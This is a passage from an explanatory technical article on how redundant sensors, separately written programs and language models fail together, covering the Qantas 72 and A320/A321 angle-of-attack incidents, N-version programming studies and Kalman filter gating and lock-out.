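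Mackall recommends that channels compare their results only if they started from the same input values. The Byzantine schemes achieve something similar by making computers agree on a reading before acting on it. He also found that the aircraft's specifications set limits for component failures, but not for how often the system could reject a working component.

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board when one of its three air data units, which measure quantities such as airspeed, began sending brief, badly wrong values (spikes) labelled as valid. Two minutes later the aircraft pitched nose-down hard enough to throw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the pitch-down to how the flight control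 computers handled three readings of the *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift.

The computers compared all three readings but normally used only the average of readings 1 and 2 for control. If either of these differed too much from the other two readings, the computers held the last valid value for 1.2 seconds. If the deviation lasted more than a second, they rejected the unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they treated the next readings as valid and used their average immediately. They resumed the normal calculation, which limited how fast the value could change, only after using this average.

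This worked for a single short spike, which was over before the hold ended. It failed when a second spike was present 1.2 seconds after the start of the first. Airbus reproduced the aircraft's recorded movements in a simulation with this sequence:

| Time after the first spike began | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Value used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the spike | about 2.3° | about 2.3° | 2.3° |
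| 0 to 1.2 seconds | spikes, then returns to normal | 2.3° | 2.3°, held from before |
| 1.2 to about 1.6 seconds | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| After about 1.6 seconds | back to normal | 2.3° | falls gradually from 26° |

The 26° is the average of 50.6° and 2.3°. Unit 3 was working normally, so the median of the three readings would have stayed near 2.3°. The rate limit did not apply to the first value after the hold, so it let the jump through, then prolonged the error by slowing the return to the correct value.

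The apparent angle of attack of 26° triggered two protections against excessive angles. One moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that pitch the nose up or down, by 4°, and the other added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' sidesticks could not affect the aircraft's pitch. The aircraft descended 650 feet.

The persistence test could not remove unit 1 because it timed each spike separately, and the second spike lasted at least 0.4 seconds but less than one second. A rule that also counted a unit's recent spikes could have excluded it, since it had been sending bad values for two minutes. A longer persistence time would also have blocked part of the response. Below 500 feet, the protection that contributed 4° waited for the angle to stay high for two seconds, so short spikes could not trigger it. At cruising altitude it acted immediately, which is safer in a real stall but makes a false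 reading more dangerous.

A second pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, involving a disagreement like those on the AFTI/F-16. Each flight control computer had one channel that issued commands and another that checked them, and the two sampled the angle of attack at slightly different times. During the spikes they calculated different values, so the checking channels reported faults in computers that were working as designed. After several such reports, the aircraft switched to more basic control rules that lacked the 4° protection, so the second elevator movement was only about 6°. The false alarms reduced the harm, but they also disabled the automatic trim.

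The accident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members. Twelve people were seriously injured, and another 39 received hospital treatment. At least 60 passengers were seated without their seat belts fastened, and the ATSB found that injuries were much more common and more severe among people who were not strapped in.

The A330 and its sister type, the A340, had flown more than 28 million hours, and investigators know of no other case in which this flaw caused a pitch-down. They classed its effect as "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and one such event in that many hours was within the rate the certification rules allowed. Airbus's engineers had foreseen that two units might deviate together and outvote the correct one, and had judged this extremely improbable. But they did not fully consider frequent spikes from a single unit in their peer reviews, safety assessment, simulations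 and tests in 1991 and 1992.

Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling the same fault in an air data unit, and later redesigned the angle-of-attack algorithm to prevent similar accidents. Northrop Grumman, which made the units, agreed to improve their self-tests. Investigators concluded that the unit had probably been labeling values of one quantity as another, but they never found what triggered it.

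## When do redundant sensors, programs or AI models fail together?

Redundant parts fail together when they share something that can go wrong, such as a design, a maintenance job, a misunderstanding or a body of training text. Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Even when such failures are rare, they can account for nearly all the failures of a system that takes a vote among its redundant parts.

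### What a shared cause does to a vote

Suppose each of three sensors fails on one flight in 1,000. A two-of-three vote fails when at least two sensors fail on the same flight. If the failures are independent, a given pair fails together on one flight in a million. There are three pairs, so the vote fails on about 3 flights in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that makes all three fail at once. That cause alone makes the vote fail on 50 flights in a million (5% of 1 in 1,000). The other 95% of failures add a little under 3 flights, for a total of about 53.

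| Share of failures with a common cause | Failures of a two-of-three vote, per million flights | Failures of a three-of-five vote, per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 13 | 10 |
| 5% | 53 | 50 |

Adding two sensors makes the vote about 300 times more reliable if all failures are independent, but hardly helps if 5% have a common cause. Halving every sensor's failure rate cuts the vote's failures from independent faults to a quarter, but those from a common cause only to a half. A common cause is also hard to discover from experience. One that accounts for just 0.3% of sensor failures doubles the vote's failure rate, yet an operator would wait about 330,000 flights on average to see it once.

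The effect of a shared failure also depends on what the failed sensors read. If their values are scattered, no two agree and the computer can at least detect that something is wrong. But two sensors will outvote the third if the shared cause gives them nearly the same wrong value. This happened on two Airbus aircraft, with the same pair of sensors each time.

### Perpignan, 2008

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 (D-AXLA) took off from Perpignan, France, for a check flight at the end of its lease. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft with high-pressure water, probably without properly masking its three angle-of-attack sensors, which have small vanes that turn with the airflow. Water got into at least two of the sensors and froze during the flight, because the aircraft heats the vanes but not the inside of the sensor bodies.

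*Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigation agency BEA, records that sensors 1 and 2 stopped moving at about 32,000 feet and stayed fixed for the rest of the flight. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, they stuck at 4.2° and 3.7°. Both angles are normal in cruising flight, so the sensors agreed with each other and, for the time being, with the expected values.

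The crew then tested the protections that stop the aircraft from flying too slowly and stalling. As an aircraft slows down, its angle of attack rises, and at set angles the computers should add thrust and limit how far the pilot can raise the nose. The protections never triggered because the stuck vanes didn't register the rising angle. Sensor 3 was still moving, and it set off a stall warning when the speed had fallen to 99 knots.

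The captain had been holding his sidestick fully back, because the test called for it and he expected the protections to activate. Airbus's manual allowed this test no lower than about 10,000 feet, but the crew began it while descending through 4,080 feet. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust and tried to lower the nose. By then the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, to its full nose-up position. As the aircraft rolled and pitched violently, the flight controls switched to their most basic mode, which has no automatic trim. The pilots received a message to trim by hand, but the captain did not, and the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The recordings end 62 seconds after the first stall warning, just before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all seven people on board.

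The frozen sensors therefore removed the protection that the crew relied on while testing whether it worked. A test of a safety system needs a margin that does not depend on the system. In this case, that margin was height.

### Pamplona, 2014

On 5 November 2014, an Airbus A321, D-AIDP, was climbing out of Bilbao with 109 people on board. The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation agency, states that angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 froze as the aircraft passed about 19,500 feet. The flight recorder shows that their readings stayed at 4.2° and 4.6°. Sensor 3 kept working.

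The flight control computers compared each of the three angles with the average of all three, and rejected a unit that was too far from it. Like those on the Qantas A330, they used only units 1 and 2 for control unless they had rejected one. If two sensors are stuck at 4.5° and the true angle is x, the average is (4.5 + 4.5 + x) / 3. The correct reading then differs from the average by two thirds of the gap between x and 4.5°, and each frozen reading differs by one third. The correct sensor therefore always reaches the rejection threshold first. Taking the median wouldn't have helped either, because it would always be 4.5°.

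The angle that triggers the stall protection falls as an aircraft flies faster. By 08:03:52 it had fallen to 4.2°, and the angle calculated from the frozen sensors was 0.3° above it. The co-pilot, who had noticed odd speed indications, disengaged the autopilot at that moment. The triggering angle is higher while the autopilot is on, so disengaging it activated the protection, and the computers ordered the nose down. The computers' rejection of unit 3 didn't cause the dive, because it came at 08:04:54, about a minute after the dive began, and unit 3 had no part in the control calculation.

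The co-pilot pulled his sidestick back by up to three quarters of its travel, but the aircraft kept descending, and its descent rate reached 4,000 feet per minute. About 45 seconds after the autopilot disengaged, the captain took over and pulled fully back. The aircraft levelled off 4,000 feet lower, but stayed level only while the captain held the stick more than halfway back.

Finding the cause took most of an hour. The aircraft's fault display listed sensor 3, the only one that worked. Technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew look up the three angles and, if necessary, switch off unit 3. The crew switched it off at 08:36, but nothing changed and they turned it back on. The technicians then reviewed the values and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen. At 08:59 the crew switched off unit 2. Since the computers had already rejected unit 3, the flight controls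 switched to simpler rules without the stall protection. The crew no longer had to pull on the stick, the autopilot worked again, and the aircraft landed safely at its destination.

The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) responded in December 2014 with an emergency order that added a procedure to the flight manual. If the protection activates wrongly, pilots are to disable it by switching off two of the three air data units. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0087* (2015) then required airlines to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors with a newer type from Thales within 7 or 22 months, depending on the model. D-AIDP had carried three sensors of the same type from UTC Aerospace, and EASA judged certain UTC sensors more susceptible to adverse weather than the Thales type. Airlines could leave a UTC sensor in the standby position, so an aircraft might now carry sensors from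 two makers. EASA did not require this mix, and its stated aim was to fit better sensors rather than more varied ones. EASA has since replaced the directive.

### Programs written apart

Copies of one program are more likely to fail together than identical sensors, because every copy has the same bugs and makes the same mistake on the same input. *N-version programming* is meant to reduce this risk by having separate teams write N programs from the same specification, then putting the programs' outputs to a vote. How much this helps depends on how often different people make the same mistake.

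In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a carefully checked reference program.

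Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software engineering research, gives 127 as the number expected if failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180° as well as 0°. In one pair of programs with this mistake, it caused one to fail 231 times and the other 37 times, and the first failed in all 37 of those cases too. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so using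 two universities gave no protection.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment measured a "casual programming process" and not proper N-version programming. They added that their own studies had found few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested for independence. Counting identical faults does not test it, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had since tested 20 programs written by a more controlled method for independence, and it also rejected independence.

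The reply is convincing on the narrow question, but voting still helped, and Knight and Leveson never claimed otherwise. Their programs failed an average of 7 times in 10,000 tests, while groups of three that voted averaged 0.4 failures, so voting cut failures about 17-fold. Given the programs' individual failure rates, voting would have cut failures more than 600-fold if the failures had been independent.

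In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They used the same specification and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the entry test. Across a million inputs, two or more of these failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Most of the failures came from a geometry error, in which many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which is sometimes smaller.

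Having the programs vote in groups of three cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single program with 10,469 failures, more than half the total for all 48 programs. Voting corrected errors that only one member of a group made, but the worst groups still failed 419 times because at least two of their members had the same bug, which came from a common misunderstanding.

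### Language models that give the same wrong answer

Different language models learn from much of the same text, so a second model is an uncertain check on the first. The largest survey of their shared mistakes is by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards and asked how often two models pick the same wrong option when both are wrong:

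| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, agreed on errors more often. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the mistakes they do make is common to all of them.

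Comparing the models with random guessing is somewhat unfair, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too. This matters for explaining the shared errors, but a vote fails whether they come from the training text or from a trick in the question.

Agreement among models is therefore weaker evidence than the number of models suggests. If N voters each have the same variance and their errors have an average correlation ρ (0 for independent errors, 1 for identical ones), they carry about as much information as this number of independent voters:

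N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured ρ for nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, the best model beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong about one time in eleven.

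A majority vote can also be less accurate than its best model, because the other models outvote it when it is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes did not show which one.

Even a perfect method of picking the right model for each question fails when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including leading ones of mid-2026 such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2%. This was more than twice the rate that Chen's statistical models predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models, though the count is small and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear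 to fail.

Pairs can't settle the matter, as a small invented example shows. Models A, B and C answer four questions, and each gets two wrong:

| Question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, every pair of models shares exactly one error, so the pairwise correlations are identical. But a majority vote gets three questions wrong in group 1 and only one in group 2. However, for each question in group 1, at least one model is right, whereas every model in group 2 gets question 1 wrong, so no method of choosing among their answers can get it right.

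### Choosing other models, or asking one model again

A natural remedy is to pair models from different developers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, examined how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the rate at which both do so is

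p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose that two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while halving each model's error rate instead lowers it to 4.2%. Gorbett and colleagues found the same fall in correlation when they paired models across families and read their verdicts from their internal activity, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A difference in model family is therefore a poor guide by itself to how often two models will fail together, and choosing a more accurate checker may help more than choosing a less closely related one.

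Choosing models by their behavior works a little better. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts by measuring how well a file-compression program could compress two models' answers together. Answers that share more structure compress better together. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups.

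Asking the same model again is cheaper but removes only the error that changes from one attempt to the next. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates this error from the error that stays the same, using rough numerical estimates. A model's repeated answers to a question varied almost independently around their average. That average was itself off, and the errors in different models' averages had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures that give less weight to extreme cases. Taking more samples from one model therefore leaves its bias in place, just as averaging the readings of a biased altimeter would, and adding other models removes less of the bias than it would if their errors were independent.

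*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) examines repeated attempts at competition mathematics. With a correlation of 0.3 between attempts, eight attempts are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. The paper tests giving each attempt a different strategy, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, and concludes that this does not work.

Programs written by AI models also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes of five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was less than 30%. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of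 the prompt.

### What makes a second source independent

A second source is useful to the extent that it is unaffected by whatever corrupts the first. The most reliable way to achieve this is to use a sensor that works on a different physical principle. Ice can jam every vane on an aircraft without affecting a gyroscope. The pilots of D-AIDP confirmed that their airspeed was correct by comparing it with the aircraft's pitch and engine power, which do not come from the vanes. For a language-model agent, the closest equivalent is to look for a different kind of evidence instead of another opinion. An agent that doubts a calculation can run it as code, and one that doubts a legal rule can read the statute. Either check is more informative than asking a second model that may have learned the same mistake.

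Using different suppliers helps prevent shared failures if their products differ internally. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the models. Using different data also helps, because two models that read the same mistaken page will agree. If three readings pass through the same network link, search tool or summarising program, a fault there can alter all three, and an attacker there can make forged sources agree.

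An independent source can be useful even if it is not very accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent gets 5% of yes/no questions wrong. One checker is also wrong 5% of the time but shares half of the agent's errors, so 2.5% of all answers are wrong but pass the check. A cruder checker is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the agent, so only 1% of all answers are wrong but pass. However, the crude checker also wrongly disputes 19% of answers, compared with 2.5% for the accurate one. The crude checker is the better choice if a dispute only triggers another look, but the worse one if a dispute stops the work.

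Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers search for common failure modes and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make parts fail separately. An agent's designer can start that search by collecting cases with known answers and counting how often the second source is wrong *when the first is wrong*. If a checker errs in 5% of all cases but in half of the cases where the agent errs, it will catch only half of the agent's mistakes.

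## How does an agent check a reading against its own prediction?

An agent with only one sensor can still check it by predicting each reading and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. To judge whether the gap is too large, the agent has to know how accurate the prediction and the sensor are. The *Kalman filter*, an algorithm that Rudolf Kalman published in 1960 and NASA used to navigate the Apollo spacecraft, keeps track of both. But if a filter understates its own error, it will reject correct readings, and each rejection makes another more likely.

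### Predict, compare, correct

A Kalman filter stores a state estimate and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. Cantone and Chirkis (2019), in *Safety Considerations With Kalman Filters*, explain its cycle for safety engineers. In outline, it has three steps:

1. **Predict.** The filter uses a model of the craft's motion to move the state estimate forward to the present. It also increases the uncertainty by an amount Q, because the model is imperfect. The designers choose Q.
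2. **Compare.** It subtracts the predicted reading from the actual one to get the residual r, and calculates how large a residual to expect. If r is much larger than that, the gate rejects the reading and the filter skips the next step.
3. **Correct.** It moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading and reduces the uncertainty. The size of the move depends on the *Kalman gain*, K, which is larger when the estimate is uncertain and the sensor is precise.

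The expected variance of the residual (the square of its standard deviation) is

S = HPHᵀ + R

P is a matrix that holds the variance of each error in the state estimate and how those errors vary together. H is the matrix that converts a state into the reading it should produce, and Hᵀ is H with its rows and columns swapped. HPHᵀ is therefore the variance of the predicted reading. R is the variance of the sensor's noise. If the state is just an altitude and the sensor measures it, H equals 1, so S = P + R and K = P / S.

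The gate rejects a reading when r²/S exceeds a limit. A limit of 9 corresponds to three standard deviations, and it rejects 0.27% of correct readings if the errors follow a bell curve. If the filter tests two independent readings together, the limit must be about 12 to keep the same rate.

Suppose the lander's altitude estimate has an uncertainty of 50 m and its altimeter has an uncertainty of 10 m. Then P is 2,500, R is 100 and S is 2,600, so a typical residual is about 51 m. If a reading is 60 m above the prediction, r²/S is 1.4 and the reading passes the check. The gain is 0.96, so the estimate rises by 58 m, and its uncertainty falls from 50 m to just under 10 m.

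One reading can also correct estimates of quantities that the sensor does not measure. Because P records how errors in the estimates vary together, GPS positions can correct a drone's estimates of its speed, tilt and gyroscope bias, as ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning* explains. Accepting a bad reading can therefore corrupt all of these estimates.

### The same jump at 59 and at 2 standard deviations

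Now the altimeter reading jumps to 3,000 m above the prediction. With the same uncertainties, r²/S is about 3,460, so the reading is 59 standard deviations from the prediction. That exceeds any sensible limit, because a limit high enough to let it through would also let through every smaller altimeter fault, even over flat ground.

This calculation leaves out the uncertainty in the ground's height. An altimeter measures the distance to the surface, so the filter predicts the reading by subtracting the mapped height of the ground from the craft's altitude. If the map may be wrong by 1,500 m near a crater, S grows by 1,500² to 2,252,600, and a typical residual is about 1,500 m. The jump is then 2 standard deviations, and r²/S is 4, which is under the limit of 9, so the filter accepts the reading. The limit was the same in both cases, so the fault was in the stated uncertainty.

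The designer also has to decide where to put those 1,500 m. If they go into R, as though the altimeter were noisy, the gain falls to 0.1% and the accepted reading moves the estimate by just 3 m. This leaves the filter without a usable estimate of the distance to the ground. Adding the height of the ground to the state works better. The filter then assigns 2,997 m of the jump to the ground and 3 m to the craft's altitude, which is about right if the lander has crossed a crater rim.

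With this allowance, the gate will also pass an altimeter fault of up to 4,500 m, and the filter will attribute the error to the ground. The allowance should therefore apply only where the map is that poor.

### How a filter locks itself out

Kalman's original filter computes P from the model, Q and R, not from the values of the readings. Each accepted reading reduces P by the same amount, whether the residual was tiny or nearly as large as the gate. If Q is too small, the basic algorithm does not correct it.

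Suppose an altimeter has a noise of 10 m. A force missing from the model pushes the altitude estimate off by 5 m every cycle, but the designers chose Q to allow for only 1 m. The prediction's stated uncertainty settles at about 3 m, and each correction removes about a tenth of the gap between reading and prediction. Ignoring noise, that gap grows from 5 m to 10 m, 14 m and so on. In the tenth cycle it reaches 33 m, just outside a gate of three standard deviations, so the filter rejects the reading. The filter then stops making corrections, and the gap grows by the full 5 m per cycle.

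| Cycle | Gap | Fixed gate | Gate that widens by Q | Gate that widens faster after rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33 m | 32 m | 32 m | 32 m |
| 12 | 43 m | 32 m | 32 m | 41 m |
| 14 | 53 m | 32 m | 32 m | 55 m (accepts) |
| 50 | 233 m | 32 m | 37 m | |

An ordinary Kalman filter's gate widens only slightly during rejections, because each prediction adds only Q to the uncertainty, and Q was wrong to begin with. In the last column, the filter adds 3 m to the estimate's standard deviation for each rejected reading, and its gate is wide enough to accept readings again after four rejections.

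If the designers had set a realistic Q, allowing for 5 m of drift per cycle, the lock-out would never have started, because the gap would have levelled off at 13 m, well inside a gate of 38 m. The estimate would have been noisier, though, because each correction would have passed on 39% of the sensor's noise instead of 10%.

Cantone and Chirkis show both ends of this tradeoff with a filter that assumed a vehicle was standing still while it moved about two feet in 20 seconds. With a small Q, the estimate was smooth but drifted away from the truth. With a Q a thousand times larger, the estimate followed the noisy readings almost exactly, which left little reason to use a filter.

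In another of their experiments, the limit itself caused a lock-out. The vehicle was stationary this time, at 1 foot, but the gate rejected anything beyond one standard deviation. The first two readings happened to be low, at 0.6 and 0.2 feet. The filter then rejected the next five, which ranged from 0.8 to 1.8, and accepted only two more, 0.6 and 0.4, because they were close to its mistaken estimate. Calculating from their settings puts the final estimate near 0.45 feet, whereas a plain average of all ten readings is 0.96.

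Lock-out can also follow a very good reading. Zanetti, DeMars and Bishop (2009), in *On Underweighting Nonlinear Measurements*, simulated a spacecraft approaching another while tracking it with a lidar, which measures distance and direction with a laser. After about 1.3 hours, the lidar lost its target for four minutes. When readings resumed, they sharply cut the filter's stated uncertainty, but in many of the 100 runs the real error shrank much less. In those runs, the next readings were more than five standard deviations from the prediction, so the filter rejected them. In a few runs the stated uncertainty grew enough during the rejections for the filter to recover, but many others diverged.

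Zanetti and colleagues report that the filter would have diverged even without the gate, so the gate was not the root cause. They used an extended Kalman filter, the usual type in navigation, which replaces curved relationships with straight-line approximations. Suppose the target is 100 m away and the estimate is off by 10 m sideways. That error changes the distance by 0.5 m, five times the lidar's noise of 0.1 m, but the straight-line approximation puts the change at zero. The filter therefore treats the reading as far more informative than it is.

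Engineers can make a filter overconfident while trying to tune it. A common method is to adjust R until r²/S averages 1 per measurement, as it should. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) points out that using only readings that passed the gate makes the sensor look more accurate than it is, because those readings already agreed with the filter. For a single measurement, a gate at two standard deviations makes the variance of r look 23% too small, while a gate at three makes it look only 3% too small.

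In a simulation by Or, a tracking filter used a gate that should pass 95% of correct readings. Tuning the filter on only the accepted readings lowered its estimate of the noise variance to 0.80 times the true value. This narrowed the gate, and the share of readings accepted fell from 93.6% to 91.0%. With a correction for the gate, the estimate was 1.04 times the true value and the share accepted was 93.9%. The feedback effect was mild in this simulation, where the filter's model was otherwise perfect.

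### Should the gate reopen?

A run of rejected readings can mean that the sensor has failed or that the filter's estimate has drifted. A filter with a fixed gate keeps rejecting readings in both cases. Widening the gate eventually lets a filter that has drifted accept good readings again, but it also lets the filter accept readings from a broken sensor if the fault lasts long enough.

Drone autopilots are mostly designed to start accepting GPS readings again after repeated rejections. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe*, which documents an open-source autopilot, describes a filter that ignores GPS positions that fail its gate, but resets its position and velocity to the GPS values if the failures continue for about seven seconds. Users can also set how far the filter's position and the GPS position may diverge before the reset. With a larger setting, the filter ignores bigger GPS glitches, but errors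 from the other sensors can build up further. According to a reply in *EKF2 Innovation Rejection*, a forum thread about the PX4 autopilot, that filter avoids locking out valid GPS data because its uncertainty grows during rejections until the gate is wide enough to accept the data.

These rules suit a drone, whose GPS glitches are usually short and whose cheap motion sensors drift quickly, but they would be a poor choice for a craft with an excellent inertial system and a GPS signal that someone may be forging. How soon an agent should start accepting a rejected sensor's readings again depends on whether the sensor or the agent's own estimate is likely to stay wrong longer.

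A filter can also limit the effect of a suspect reading instead of fully accepting or rejecting it. *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests hard rejection, giving a suspect reading less weight, and clipping its residual to a maximum size. With the original lander figures, accepting the 3,000 m jump moves the estimate by 2,885 m, rejecting it leaves the estimate unchanged, and clipping the residual at three standard deviations moves the estimate by 147 m. Clipping limits the damage from a single glitch, but a run of suspect readings can still move the estimate, whether they are correct or wrong.

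Many other methods increase an uncertainty when they detect an outlier. *Iteratively Saturated Kalman Filtering* (2025) notes that some increase the sensor's noise, R, while others increase the uncertainty of the model and of the estimate, P. The residual alone cannot show which to increase. A larger R makes the filter follow the reading less, which is right if the sensor is faulty, whereas a larger P makes it follow the reading more, which is right if the estimate has drifted.

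### NASA's remedies

The fullest guide to these problems is a NASA handbook, *Navigation Filter Best Practices* (Carpenter and D'Souza, 2025), which collects the methods that the agency's navigators developed from the Gemini programme onwards. Carpenter and D'Souza report that the agency's navigation filters supported dozens of early missions and well over a hundred Space Shuttle flights, with no failure ever attributed to an extended Kalman filter. That record supports the practices as a whole but can't show how much each one contributed.

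The handbook gives an unusual reason for gating, which it calls *measurement editing*. According to the handbook, an extended filter needs a gate even if its sensors behave exactly as specified, because a large correction would move the estimate outside the region where the straight-line approximation works. It also says that a purely linear filter doesn't need a gate, but this is true only if the filter's sensors never fail. In Or's linear simulation, which had no faults, adding a fixed gate raised the average position error from 3.3 to 5.4.

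*Underweighting* adds a fraction of HPHᵀ to S, so that a precise reading produces a smaller correction and reduces the uncertainty less. The Space Shuttle's filter added 20% whenever its position uncertainty exceeded 1,000 m. With a nearly perfect sensor, one reading could reduce an uncertainty of 1,000 m to about 410 m at best, whereas an ordinary filter would reduce it to the level of the sensor's noise. In the lidar simulation, a version of this method let the filter recover after the gap. The handbook advises against multiplying R instead, because the error from the straight-line approximation depends on how uncertain the estimate is, not on the sensor's noise.

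*Bias states* are extra entries in the state that let the filter estimate persistent errors, such as a constant altimeter bias, which averaging cannot remove. The designer also has to say how the bias may change:

- If the filter treats the bias as constant, its uncertainty about the bias shrinks towards zero, and it stops noticing later changes.
- If the bias can wander freely, the uncertainty grows without limit whenever readings stop, which can eventually exceed the largest number the computer can store.
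- The handbook recommends a model in which the bias wanders but tends to return to zero, so the uncertainty levels off. Its drawback is that the filter gradually forgets a real bias during a long gap in the data.

A similar problem arises when one filter's output becomes another filter's input, as when a GPS receiver smooths its positions before reporting them. Successive reports then have similar errors, but the second filter treats each report as independent evidence and underestimates its uncertainty.

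Operators should be able to override the gate. The handbook recommends a command with three settings for each type of measurement. "Accept" leaves the decision to the gate, "inhibit" rejects the measurement whatever the gate decides, and "force" uses it regardless. Engineers on the ground may know that a sensor is broken even though its readings look plausible, or they may know from ground-station tracking that the filter is wrong. An override requires time to send a command, which a lander in its last minute does not have.

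The handbook also recommends a *backup ephemeris*, a separate prediction of the craft's path that measurements don't alter, so bad readings can't corrupt it. The craft can compare the filter with this backup, restart the filter from it, or navigate by it in safe mode. The backup can be crude. One type NASA has used in Earth orbit is accurate only to tens of kilometres, which is enough to point an antenna but not to reveal a 3 km error. On long missions, the craft has to refresh the backup from the filter now and then, and if the filter is already wrong, the backup will be wrong too.

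Finally, operators should be able to reset the uncertainty without changing the estimate. No extended filter is guaranteed to stay close to the truth, and a full restart discards an estimate that may still be good. Resetting the uncertainty widens the gate so that new readings can correct the drift. In the 5 m drift example, a reset to 50 m in cycle 14 would make the 53 m gap about one standard deviation, and the next correction would remove nearly all of it. If the same reset came in cycle 50, the gap would be 233 m, or 4.6 standard deviations, and the gate would still reject the reading. The handbook therefore recommends this reset when the estimate has probably not yet been corrupted.

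NASA's Orion capsule used several of these methods on its first test flight in December 2014, which Zanetti, Holt and colleagues describe in *Absolute Navigation Performance of the Orion Exploration Flight Test 1*. Its filter applied underweighting and rejected GPS measurements more than five standard deviations from the prediction. The software attributed a few rejections to bad measurements, but treated repeated rejections as a sign that the sensor or the filter had failed. The capsule also maintained an estimate based only on its motion sensors, and kept three barometric altimeters out of the filter as a backup in case it diverged.

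The filter rejected no measurements during the flight, partly because the engineers had deliberately overstated the GPS noise, at 60 feet or more for each distance to a satellite. The GPS residuals were nearly always under half a standard deviation. The flight therefore tested the receiver more than the gate. With these settings, a sudden GPS error of 300 feet could have passed the gate.

### Range, rate and cross-sensor checks

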